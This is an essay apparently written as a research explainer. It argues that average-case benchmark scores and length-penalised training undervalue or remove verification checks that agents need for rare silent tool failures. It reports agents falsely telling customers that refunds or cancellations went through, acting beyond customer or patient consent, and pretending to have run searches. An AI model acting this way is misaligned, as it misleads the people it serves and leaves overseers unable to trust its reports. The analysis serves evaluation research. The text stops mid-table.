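# Why average-case metrics undervalue checks that pay off only in rare errors

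## What these checks are and how agents are usually scored

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it look up records, change bookings, send messages and move money. Developers often add checks that don't advance the task itself, such as having the agent ask the customer to approve a change or look at the record afterwards to see whether the change was made. Each check adds a little work to every task but helps only on the few where something has gone wrong. The usual scores for agents reflect this extra work but little of the benefit.

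*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) analyzes one run where this happened. A simulated airline customer, Sophia, has seven reservations and suspects that she made some of them by mistake. The agent, running on the now old model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fetches all seven, finds three flights on 17 May and two on 22 May, and asks which ones to cancel. Sophia picks two. The agent calls the cancellation tool twice, then tells her that both reservations are cancelled and that the refunds will take five to seven business days. It never fetches the reservations again to check whether the cancellations took effect. The task comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of customer-service work. The run scored 1.0, the highest possible score, because the database ended up in the right state.

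If one of the two cancellations had failed silently, with the tool reporting success although nothing in the database had changed, the agent would have had no reason to write a different message. Sophia would still hold a seat on a flight she could not take, and a refund of one or several thousand dollars would never reach her card. She might find out from a statement weeks later, possibly after the plane had left. One more tool call would have shown that the reservation was still active, and the agent could have tried again or passed the case to a person. Sharma and colleagues say the reason to check twice is that tool calls in live systems can fail silently or return stale data.

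The benchmark would have given that run a 0, since the database would no longer have matched the answer key. The scoring rule can therefore detect this failure, but the failure did not occur in the test.

To the customer, a silent failure looks like good service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer $686 has been refunded to their card when the database has no record of a refund. Across runs of τ²-bench by eight newer model families, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they had failed and 47% of the retail tasks they had failed. These figures include false claims from any cause, including the agent's own mistakes, so they don't measure how often tools fail. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, the share was 3%. This is consistent with the idea that checking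 the result independently catches false claims, but the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and Advani wants more environments of this kind before drawing a causal conclusion.

### What counts as a check

From here on, a check means any step that confirms, validates or re-reads something before or after an action but does not itself advance the task. Fetching two of Sophia's seven reservations again at the end would have been a check, but fetching all seven at the start was not, because the agent needed them to find the duplicates.

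That second fetch is a read-back, in which the agent reads the stored record after a change to check that it took place. In a confirmation, the agent asks a person to approve an action before taking it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to move a flight to 7 March. The agent reads the booking, states that a $50 fee applies, asks whether to go ahead, and changes the booking only after the customer says yes. If the agent has misread the date or the fee, the customer can point out the mistake.

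Input validation tests whether the details of a request are well formed and consistent before anything acts on them. This check can be built into the tool or left to the agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of τ²-bench, does both in its simulations of an online shop and an airline. The tool returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but it accepts any number the agent enters for paid bags, so the agent has to work out the correct number from the policy. The difference matters here because an agent can skip only the checks that are left to it.

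An authorisation check tests whether an agent may take a particular action for a particular person. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. In one, the agent asked for and received the patient's permission to contact his primary care office. It later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and shared his date of birth and insurance number, citing the earlier consent, which did not cover the clinic. An authorisation check at the time of booking would have compared the clinic's name with the terms of the consent.

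The last common form is reconciliation after a crash. If a program crashes after sending a payment instruction but before logging the result, its log doesn't show whether the money moved. The program may then pay twice if it resends the instruction, or not at all if it drops it. Reconciliation compares the log with the payment provider's record to determine whether the payment went through before the agent does anything else, and it finds nothing on days without crashes.

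### How a benchmark scores a run

Most agent benchmarks of this type grade the final result of a run and ignore the steps that led to it. τ-bench multiplies two scores, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the answer key, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain the required information. In a sample task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but she can make only the return or the exchange and prefers whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to return the bottle and its messages to her include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It may look up any number of records in any order. The headline result is the average score over all tasks, 115 for the shop and 50 for the airline.

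τ²-bench offers further criteria, among them whether the agent took each expected action, and lets every task choose its own. In practice the end state dominates. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which scores agents the same way, notes that most tasks leave the extra criteria out of the main reward, and that a single yes or no on the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

Scoring agents by the final state has several advantages. An agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight. Graders written as ordinary code are fast, cheap and reproducible, and they avoid the disagreements that arise among human judges. They also don't penalize an agent for reaching the right result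 by an unexpected route. Averaging final-state scores is a sensible way to compare two models on the same work or to notice that a recent update broke something. Anthropic recommends keeping a suite of tasks that the agent should pass nearly every time, so that any drop stands out.

Many reports put cost or time next to the score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *AI Agents That Matter* after re-running several coding agents on a standard set of 164 programming problems. One elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much as a simple baseline that asked the model again when its code failed, and even the best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than that baseline. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown the difference in cost. The BABA-Bench results also list steps and dollars per case beside the success rates. Claude Opus 5 reached every required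 outcome in 81.6% of its runs, at 71 steps and $5.46 a case, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 53.9%, at 69 steps and $1.63 a case.

In a table like that, a read-back adds a step and roughly 2 to 8 cents, at those two models' average cost per step. If the change went through, the read-back adds nothing to the success rate, so it looks like the needless complexity that Kapoor and colleagues were right to expose.

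Researchers have known from the start that an agent can get a perfect score despite skipping a check. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit approval, which the shop's policy forbids, and still earn full marks. Cao and colleagues later found violations of this sort in 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes, depending on the model and domain. In one run, a customer asked for a refund as a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and the agent sent $2,580 to a gift card without asking. The run passed because the answer key happened to list the gift card. In BABA-Bench, where the software checks every action against the permissions and evidence the agent has at that moment, 254 of the 921 runs that reached all required outcomes broke a rule along the way.

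These audits, however, only establish whether the agent followed the procedure, and a procedure can require worthless checks or omit a very valuable one. Sophia's airline had no rule about re-reading a cancelled booking. AgentPex, the auditing tool of Sharma and colleagues, had used a language model to generate a plan for the task, and the step came from that plan. AgentPex flagged the omission, as it did in other runs, and marked the run down to 85 out of 100. But it caps the total at the lowest of its critical marks, and it also gave the agent 85 for four slips of tone. The score doesn't estimate the value of the missing read-back. Cao and colleagues concede a similar limit in their method, which disqualifies a run for any violation, regardless of severity. Their efficiency measure even counts "post-completion queries" against an agent, and a read-back after the final change is one.

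A defender of outcome scoring could reply that a check's value depends only on its effect on outcomes. That seems right, but we still have to decide which outcomes to count and how much weight to give each.

### Four quantities and an example

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that an average success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. For safety, they use the classical engineering definition of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. The value of a check depends on those two quantities, the share of errors it catches, and the resources needed to run it.

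In an invented example, an agent handles 100,000 refunds a month for a retailer. For 1 in 2,000 refunds, the payment tool reports success but doesn't record the refund. The developers can have the agent check the payment record after each refund.

| Quantity | Meaning | Refund read-back (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate, *p* | Share of tasks containing an error the check could catch | 1 in 2,000 |
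| Detection rate, *d* | Share of those errors the check catches in time to prevent the loss | 90% |
| Loss, *L* | Average cost of one such error when nothing catches it | $400 |
| Running cost, *c* | What the check costs on each task, whether or not anything is wrong | $0.02 |

The $400 covers everything that follows when a promised refund does not arrive, such as calls to support, a dispute with the card company and a customer who shops elsewhere. The detection rate is below 100% because a read-back can miss a failed refund, for instance by reading a stored copy that already shows the refund as complete. A read-back can also raise a false alarm. If the stored copy is a few seconds behind, the agent finds no refund, concludes that the payment failed and holds up a case in which everything had worked. The example leaves out the cost of false alarms for now.

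Fifty refunds a month fail silently on these figures. The read-back catches 45 of them and costs $2,000.

Without the read-back, the retailer loses an average of 20 cents per refund. With it, the retailer spends 2 cents per refund on the check and loses another 2 cents to the faults that slip through, for a net gain of $16,000 a month. The average loss over all 100,000 refunds therefore shows the check's value, even though nearly all of the refunds are uneventful. The mistake is to average correctness instead of loss, over a test set in which the fault hardly occurs.

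Either half of that mistake is enough to hide the benefit. Suppose the developers score correctness on the real stream of refunds, including the faults. If the agent makes no other errors, the read-back raises accuracy from 99.95% to 99.995%, but both round to 100.0% in a results table with one decimal place. If the developers instead count money, but on test tasks where the payment tool always works, the read-back adds 2 cents per refund and shows no benefit.

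The check might really be a waste. If the payment tool failed only once in 50,000 refunds, the same read-back would prevent less than a cent of loss for every 2 cents it cost, and the developers would be right to remove it. Whether the check is worth its cost depends on *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*, and a test in which nothing goes wrong measures only *c*.

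## Why an ordinary test set cannot see the benefit

Suppose the retailer's developers test the refund agent with and without the read-back on 500 refunds. They will probably find that the read-back adds cost but no benefit. This can happen for several reasons, and a larger test set helps with only some of them.

### A gain too small for the score

The read-back raises accuracy by the fault rate times the detection rate, *p* × *d*, which is 0.0005 × 0.9 = 0.00045, or 0.045 percentage points. Over 500 refunds, that is an average of 0.225 extra successes. The read-backs also add 500 tool calls and $10, and the developers could measure both from the first ten runs.

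Counting money instead of successes does not solve this alone. On average, the read-back prevents 0.225 × $400 = $90 of loss per test set of 500 refunds, nine times its cost. But about 80% of test sets contain no fault that the read-back would catch, so they show a loss of $10. The other 20% show a gain of $390 or more. A team that runs one such test is therefore four times as likely to conclude that the check wastes money as that it saves money.

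### Tests without a single fault

The chance that the test contains no silent failure is 0.9995^500, or about 78%, which is slightly below 80% because the read-back misses one fault in ten. After a clean test, the developers can still ask how high the fault rate might be.

With *n* tasks and a fault rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no fault is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate at least 95% of such tests would contain a fault. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons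 who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

If a test of 500 refunds finds no silent failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, twelve times the true rate. At 100,000 refunds a month, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 600 silent failures a month. By the same equation, the developers would need to test about 6,000 refunds to have a 95% chance of including even one silent failure.

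Using the bound as an estimate would also be a mistake. At a fault rate of 0.6%, the read-back would prevent $2.16 of loss per refund, but it actually prevents 18 cents. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing upper 95% bounds out of caution can backfire in later decisions. It recommends basing the estimate on everything already known about the event and keeping the remaining uncertainty in view. This advice is relevant to anyone who wants to remove a check because a test found no faults.

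### Noise between runs

Even when the test includes faults at their natural rate, the agent's other mistakes can drown out the gain. Suppose the agent gets 90% of refunds right without the read-back and 90.045% with it, and the developers try each version on its own random sample. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.90045 × 0.09955) ÷ 0.00045² ≈ 7 million

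The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two pass-or-fail scores, and the last term is the square of the gain. The two groups together need 14 million refunds, almost twelve years of the retailer's business.

Nearly all of this noise comes from mistakes unrelated to the read-back. The developers can remove the noise by running the same refunds, with the same faults, through both versions. If nothing else varies, the outcomes differ only where a fault occurs and the read-back catches it, which is 0.045% of tasks, and every difference favours the read-back. If the check had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of six out of six going in one direction would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. That is below the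 usual 5% threshold, but five out of five would not be enough because its probability is about 6%.

The developers need 6 ÷ 0.00045, or about 13,000, refunds to expect six differences. Even then, there is about a 45% chance that they get fewer than six. They need about 17,500 refunds for 80% power.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that this kind of pairing reduced the number of questions needed to compare different models by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. In the refund example, the factor is about 400 because the comparison is between two versions of the same agent, which should agree on almost everything.

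Repeated runs of real agents agree much less often than that. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Two runs can end in different states and still both pass or both fail. But if chance alone changed the verdict on 5% of the refunds, the paired comparison would need about 2 million refunds. The developers can avoid most of this chance variation because the read-back comes after the refund. They can save each run when the payment tool replies, then continue it once with the read-back and once without.

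Ordinary benchmarks can miss differences much larger than the read-back's gain of 0.045 points. *PolyRoute* (2026) uses 322 items to test how well systems route requests in twelve languages. It calculates that a gap between its five best fine-tuned systems would have to reach 3.6 points, 80 times the read-back's gain, for the test to detect it reliably under a stricter 1% limit on false positives. Even on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. The published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%.

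### Failures that all count the same

A pass-or-fail score counts a misformatted reply and a lost payment as one failure each. Suppose the retailer must choose between two releases of its agent. The first keeps the read-back but garbles the date in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and each garbled date leads to a $1 follow-up message. The second has correct dates but no read-back. The table gives invented results for a month of 100,000 refunds, excluding any other mistakes.

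| | Read-back, garbled dates | No read-back, correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misformatted replies | 100 | 0 |
| Lost refunds | 5 | 50 |
| Failures in the score | 105 | 50 |
| Cost of failures | $2,100 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the read-back | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total cost | $4,100 | $20,000 |

The second release fails less than half as often but causes almost five times as much loss. A larger test that counts all failures equally would only make the developers more confident in the wrong choice. To rank the releases correctly, they have to weight each failure by the loss it causes. They might also report CVaR, the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases, so that a few very large losses stand out. But weights have no effect on a failure that never occurs in the test.

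### Tools that never fail

When simulated tools never fail, *p* is zero, and running 5 million tasks shows no more about the read-back's benefit than running 500. By the rule of three, a million refunds without a fault would put the fault rate below 3 in a million, but only for the simulated payment tool.

Live tools do fail silently. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of 15 scientific tools that found 91 failures in which a call appeared to succeed but some of the information or functionality was missing. Of these, 52 arose in the tools' own interfaces and 25 in the wrapper code that connects them to agents. The audit shows that *p* should not be assumed to be zero, but it can't supply a value, because that depends on how often agents run into each failure.

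Even tests designed to include faults can omit the case where a tool returns success without changing anything. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) found evidence of this failure on the issue pages of software projects, but lists it among eight further kinds of failure that did not fit its categories or needed infrastructure beyond its scope.

An estimate from a very large sample can still be far off if the test environment differs from the live one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They had the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting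 as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the released model produced 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test and live environments. They estimate that without those differences, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

### How low a failure rate can testing establish?

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 1 in a billion. At that rate, a computer runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs along the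 way and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive what a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge may conclude from a perfect record. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours without one is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If we count refunds instead of hours, 500 clean refunds give an even chance that the next 500 will be clean too. The chance of a month of 100,000 refunds without a silent failure is 500 ÷ 100,500, or about 0.5%.

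A tester can be more confident than the test results alone justify only by bringing in other evidence, and for very low failure rates nearly all the confidence has to come from that evidence. For example, a tester who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, has to be nearly that confident before testing starts.

Littlewood and Strigini also explain that rare faults remain because developers find and fix frequent ones first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. The same probably happens with agents. Developers fix the errors that recur in their tests, so a check that has been in place for a while mostly guards against errors too rare to appear in those tests.

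The refund agent is a far easier case than a flight computer, since its payment tool fails 50 times a month. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which the number of samples needed is the failure rate divided by the square of the acceptable standard error. For the retailer, a standard error of a tenth of the fault rate requires 200,000 refunds, or two months of business. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the same relative precision requires 10 million samples. Williams and colleagues similarly say of their own method that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. On those figures, the chance is about 10%.

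The older results also allow exceptions. Butler and Finelli noted one for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

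Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the main doubts to the test equipment and the oracle, the record of what really happened that testers use to score each run. I think the same doubts apply to the refund agent. The retailer could probably simulate 200,000 refunds, but the result would be no better than its simulation of the payment tool.

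### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is tiny next to the whole score | Report results on faulty tasks separately, with the running cost beside them | How common such tasks are |
| The test happens to contain no faults | Run more tasks, sample where faults are likely, or introduce faults | How much each fault costs |
| Other mistakes drown out the gain | Run the same tasks and faults with and without the check | Chance differences between runs |
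| All failures count the same | Weight each failure by its cost | Failures missing from the test |
| The tools never fail | Introduce faults deliberately | The fault rate in live use |

Sampling where faults are likely can greatly reduce the testing needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of its traffic. Their tool proves that all other inputs are safe and then samples only the risky ones, so each sample is about 176 times as informative. Kim and colleagues found that language models' errors on school mathematics problems also cluster. In one set of problems, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. They sampled such cases more often and then corrected for the extra sampling, which required up to 156 times fewer model runs.

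This approach works only if something about the task predicts the fault. If the payment tool fails mostly on cards from one bank, the developers can test more of those cards. If it fails during brief outages, choosing different refund requests won't make the fault appear more often, so the developers have to introduce it themselves.

Even a small test can measure the read-back's detection rate if the developers introduce faults. If the payment tool fails silently in 250 of the 500 test refunds, they can estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. They can't estimate it from clean runs. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) tested agents on 15,456 cases with disturbances at different stages of a tool call and found that performance dropped sharply despite high success on clean runs, especially when the disturbance affected what the tool returned. But the developers can't estimate *p* from the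 refund test, because they chose to make half of the refunds fail, so they have to get it from live operation.

### When the average gets it right

An ordinary average measures a check's value correctly when the errors are frequent, similar in cost and present in the test. Suppose 1 refund in 20 failed silently instead of 1 in 2,000. The read-back would add 4.5 percentage points to a baseline of 90%, and the developers would need only about 550 tasks per group to detect the gain, even without pairing. A 500-task test would contain about 25 faults. If every failure cost about the same, the more accurate version would also have lower losses, and the developers would only have to compare the saving with the running cost.

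Some benchmarks do include errors at rates like this. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls with a probability of 10% or 30%, and found that some of its more demanding tasks were particularly sensitive to this. An agent can notice these explicit rejections without a read-back, but the results show that faults can affect an average score when they are frequent enough.

A gain that no affordable test can detect may still be worth paying for, depending on the check's running cost and the loss from an error. If we ignore false alarms, a check pays for itself once the accuracy it adds, *p* × *d*, exceeds the running cost divided by the loss, *c* ÷ *L*. For the refund read-back, that threshold is $0.02 ÷ $400, or 0.005 percentage points, far below anything an ordinary test could measure. If a failed refund cost only 50 cents to fix, the threshold would be 4 points. A test with about 700 tasks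 per version could usually detect a gain of that size, so if it included faults at their live rate and found no gain, the developers would have good reason to drop the check.

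## How optimising for speed, cost or score removes checks

If the retailer's developers compare the refund agent with and without the read-back on a test set that contains no faults, both versions get the same score, but the one without the read-back is cheaper to run. The developers ship the cheaper version, which is the correct choice given the evidence they have.

Checks can disappear without anyone intending to cut corners. An engineer may delete a step during ordinary maintenance because it has never changed a result. A buyer may pick the cheaper of two equally accurate agents without knowing that only the more expensive one reads records back. An automated search that ranks prompts by success and then by cost can drop a check without anyone reviewing the change. In each case, versions with and without the check get the same test score, and the cheaper one is chosen. Over many releases,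 an agent can lose one check after another because each removal looks like an improvement.

Training can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts at a refund and all succeed, four with a read-back and four without. The reward is 1 for success, minus a small penalty for length, and the read-back adds 0.02 to that penalty. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The attempts without the read-back then score +1 and those with it −1, the same scores they would get if all the attempts without the read-back had succeeded and all those with it had failed.

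If the agent gets 90% of refunds right and its mistakes are independent, about 43% of groups of eight contain no failure, and the ranking within those groups depends only on length. At a fault rate of 1 in 2,000, only about one group in 250 would contain a silent failure.

### Two older ideas from economics

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Among agents not tuned on a benchmark, a high success rate probably goes with careful work in general. Once developers tune for success and low cost, they select whatever improves those two numbers, and dropping a read-back lowers cost without hurting the success rate.

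*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. With two tasks and a bonus for each unit of measured output, the worker adds effort to the measured task until the bonus for doing more no longer outweighs the extra effort. If both tasks draw on the same attention, more effort on one makes effort on the other harder, so a larger bonus reduces the unmeasured work. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay no bonus.

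An AI agent's situation differs from that of the worker in the model, who willingly does some unmeasured work on a fixed wage until a bonus draws effort away from it. For the agent, a cost penalty counts directly against the read-back, which earns no credit in a test without faults.

The remedies carry over better. An employer can find a way to measure the neglected task, weaken the bonus, or give the task to someone else. The retailer's developers could add failed refunds to the test or give cost less weight. They could also build the read-back into the payment tool so that the agent can't skip it.

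### Reasoning models that re-check their answers

Researchers have studied the loss of checks most closely in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. These models often reach an answer and then go over it again, sometimes several times. This repeated review counts as a check here because it does not advance the task.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answer after first stating one. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems, and had a language model mark every point where a response stated a candidate answer. They called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended in the same answer or another correct one, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text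 after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, the word fragments that developers pay for, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The next experiment left out the reflections. A small detector monitored the model Qwen3-8B as it worked and stopped it at its first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

The error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, which is a quarter more errors. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, the model wrote about half as many tokens, but its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The loss of reflections may not account for the whole difference, since the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had properly finished its first answer. Still, when errors are rare, a check that almost never changes an answer can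 prevent a large share of them.

Kang and colleagues also found a benefit that counting corrections would miss. They trained two smaller models on worked solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on the solutions with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the solutions with the least. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. A developer who removes re-checking from the training data because it rarely corrects anything could therefore make the model's first answers less accurate.

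### Training that penalises length

Early stopping cuts a model off from outside. Several groups have instead trained models to stop sooner of their own accord.

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, penalised a model for every token it wrote, with a larger penalty on problems it solved in most of its attempts. The penalty did not single out checks. A small maths model trained this way wrote responses about half as long as before. Phrases such as "check" and "verify" fell from 7.1 to 2.4 per response, and signs of backtracking such as "wait" fell from 34.9 to 13.3. Both fell by more than 60%, so the penalty reduced checking more than it reduced text overall.

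In these tests, accuracy fell from 81% to 80% on MATH-500 and rose slightly on two harder sets. The comparison probably favours the model that gives shorter responses, because every response had to fit within 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on the competition problems and must often have reached that limit.

Doing less work on easy problems is sensible in maths, where a high success rate is good evidence that the next answer will be right too. It is riskier for something like refunds. Nearly every refund goes through, so a penalty for extra work that rises with the success rate would be close to its maximum, and the faults the read-back is meant to catch would barely lower it.

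*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a training reward that directly targets re-checking by subtracting the share of a response's tokens that come after the first correct answer. The reward does not penalise the model for correcting an initial wrong answer. In an example from a mathematics competition, the original model reached the correct answer, 116, and then verified it seven times. After the most aggressive version of the training, it gave the answer without verifying it.

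Across seven tests, that version shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28%, while average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Accuracy on the 2025 competition problems fell further, from 68.5% to 62.4%, which the average doesn't show.

This reward has an answer key behind it, but a model at work does not. When it decides whether to check, it can't know whether its answer is already correct, so training can only teach it to check where errors are common enough. How common depends on the reward. Suppose the retailer's developers used a reward of this form, and the read-back made up 2% of each response:

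- When the refund has gone through, the read-back costs 0.02 of reward.
- When the refund has failed silently, the read-back has a 90% chance of turning a reward of 0 into a reward of 1.

The two balance when 0.9 × *p* = 0.02 × (1 − *p*), which gives a fault rate of about 1 in 46. Below that rate, training would teach the agent to skip the read-back. Ignoring false alarms, the read-back saves more money than it costs at any fault rate above 1 in 18,000. The retailer's actual rate of 1 in 2,000 falls between these thresholds, so training would remove a check that saves nine times what it costs. This happens because the reward, like any pass-or-fail score, does not include the $400 at stake.

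However, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, provide the best evidence that much of the re-checking in these models was not useful. They trained two small models with penalties on length and on words such as "wait" and "hmm". The smaller model's responses became 53.1% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The larger model's became 35.0% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. With only the reflection penalty, the smaller model still gained 5.6 points.

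Some of that gain may come from the extra training on maths problems, which also rewarded correct answers. Yu, Gao and colleagues note that wrong responses contain more reflection than correct ones, but hard problems could cause both. Even so, a model that writes half as much and gets more answers right can't have relied heavily on the text it dropped.

### A flat line with wide error bars

A developer can also vary the number of checks and see whether accuracy changes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models*, using 100 reasoning questions from the Big-Bench Hard collection. The model answered, criticised its own answer, and either confirmed or revised it. Accuracy was 74% with a limit of one, two or three rounds, and 73% with a limit of four.

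On 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 74% runs from about 65% to 82%. The sweep's results are therefore consistent with the check having no effect, but the sweep could also have missed a gain or loss of several points. In a separate session, the same model scored 81% on the same questions with a single answer each, a bigger change than any in the sweep. A comparison on 500 questions is stronger evidence that the score stays flat, with 73.8% for a single answer and 74.0% for up to three rounds.

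Yu, Liu and colleagues also reported results for the first round of criticism in the larger set, where 26% of the first answers were wrong. The criticism proposed revising 38% of the wrong answers (10 of the 26 percentage points) and confirmed the rest. It also raised false alarms by proposing revisions to 8% of the right answers (6 of the 74 points). Since accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, most revisions either failed to repair the wrong answers or spoiled about as many right ones.

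The same procedure helped more on other questions, raising accuracy from 93.6% to 97.8% on school arithmetic and from 26.2% to 40.4% on competition maths, with 500 questions in each set. A team that had tested only on Big-Bench Hard would have had good reason to remove the check, and would have lost 14 points on competition maths as a result.

### Agents that use tools

Reading back a record gives a model new evidence, while re-deriving an answer does not. If the payment tool reported that a refund succeeded, a model that thinks about the refund again will probably reach the same conclusion. The finding that models seldom correct themselves by thinking longer is therefore weak evidence about the value of checking the database.

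Evidence on tool-using agents comes mostly from audits of finished runs. In the audit that flagged the missing read-back in Sophia's case, Sharma and colleagues examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score. Their auditing tool found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%).

That figure says much less about skipped checks than it seems to. Across all 140 of the model's runs, including the failures, the tool counted 723 violations:

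| Violation | Count | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the customer and tool call sent together | 449 | Protocol |
| Skipped verification | 30 | Check |
| Sum worked out without the required calculator | 11 | Safeguard against slips |
| Subjective comment | 7 | Style |
| Other | 226 | Mixed |

Skipped verifications make up about 4% of all violations, or under 6% including missing calculator calls. In one of the calculator cases, the agent added $248 and $259 without the tool and correctly got $507. The most common violation breaks a rule about the order of messages and usually makes no difference to the customer. These counts cover all 140 runs, so they don't show how many of the 48 successful runs lacked a check, but most of the violations in those runs may well have been of the harmless kind.

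The counts also differ between models with similar scores. Of the three models in the audit, all now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped the most verifications. The model o4-mini never sent a message and a tool call together, but in 7 instances it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. Their success rates on the benchmark, 41.4% and 38.6% respectively, would not have helped a developer see either problem.

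Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent which does arithmetic in its head may be saving time or tokens, but the audit can't establish that. An agent may skip a read-back because training made read-backs rarer, or because it never learned to do them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training for speed, as Xiang and colleagues did for maths.

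The procedure-aware evaluation by Cao and colleagues shows more clearly what happens when a developer selects on the score. They found that 27% to 78% of successes hid a violation, and they call these corrupt successes. The table shows their results for online retail, with the average time per task in the last column.

| Model | Success rate | Success without a violation | Seconds |
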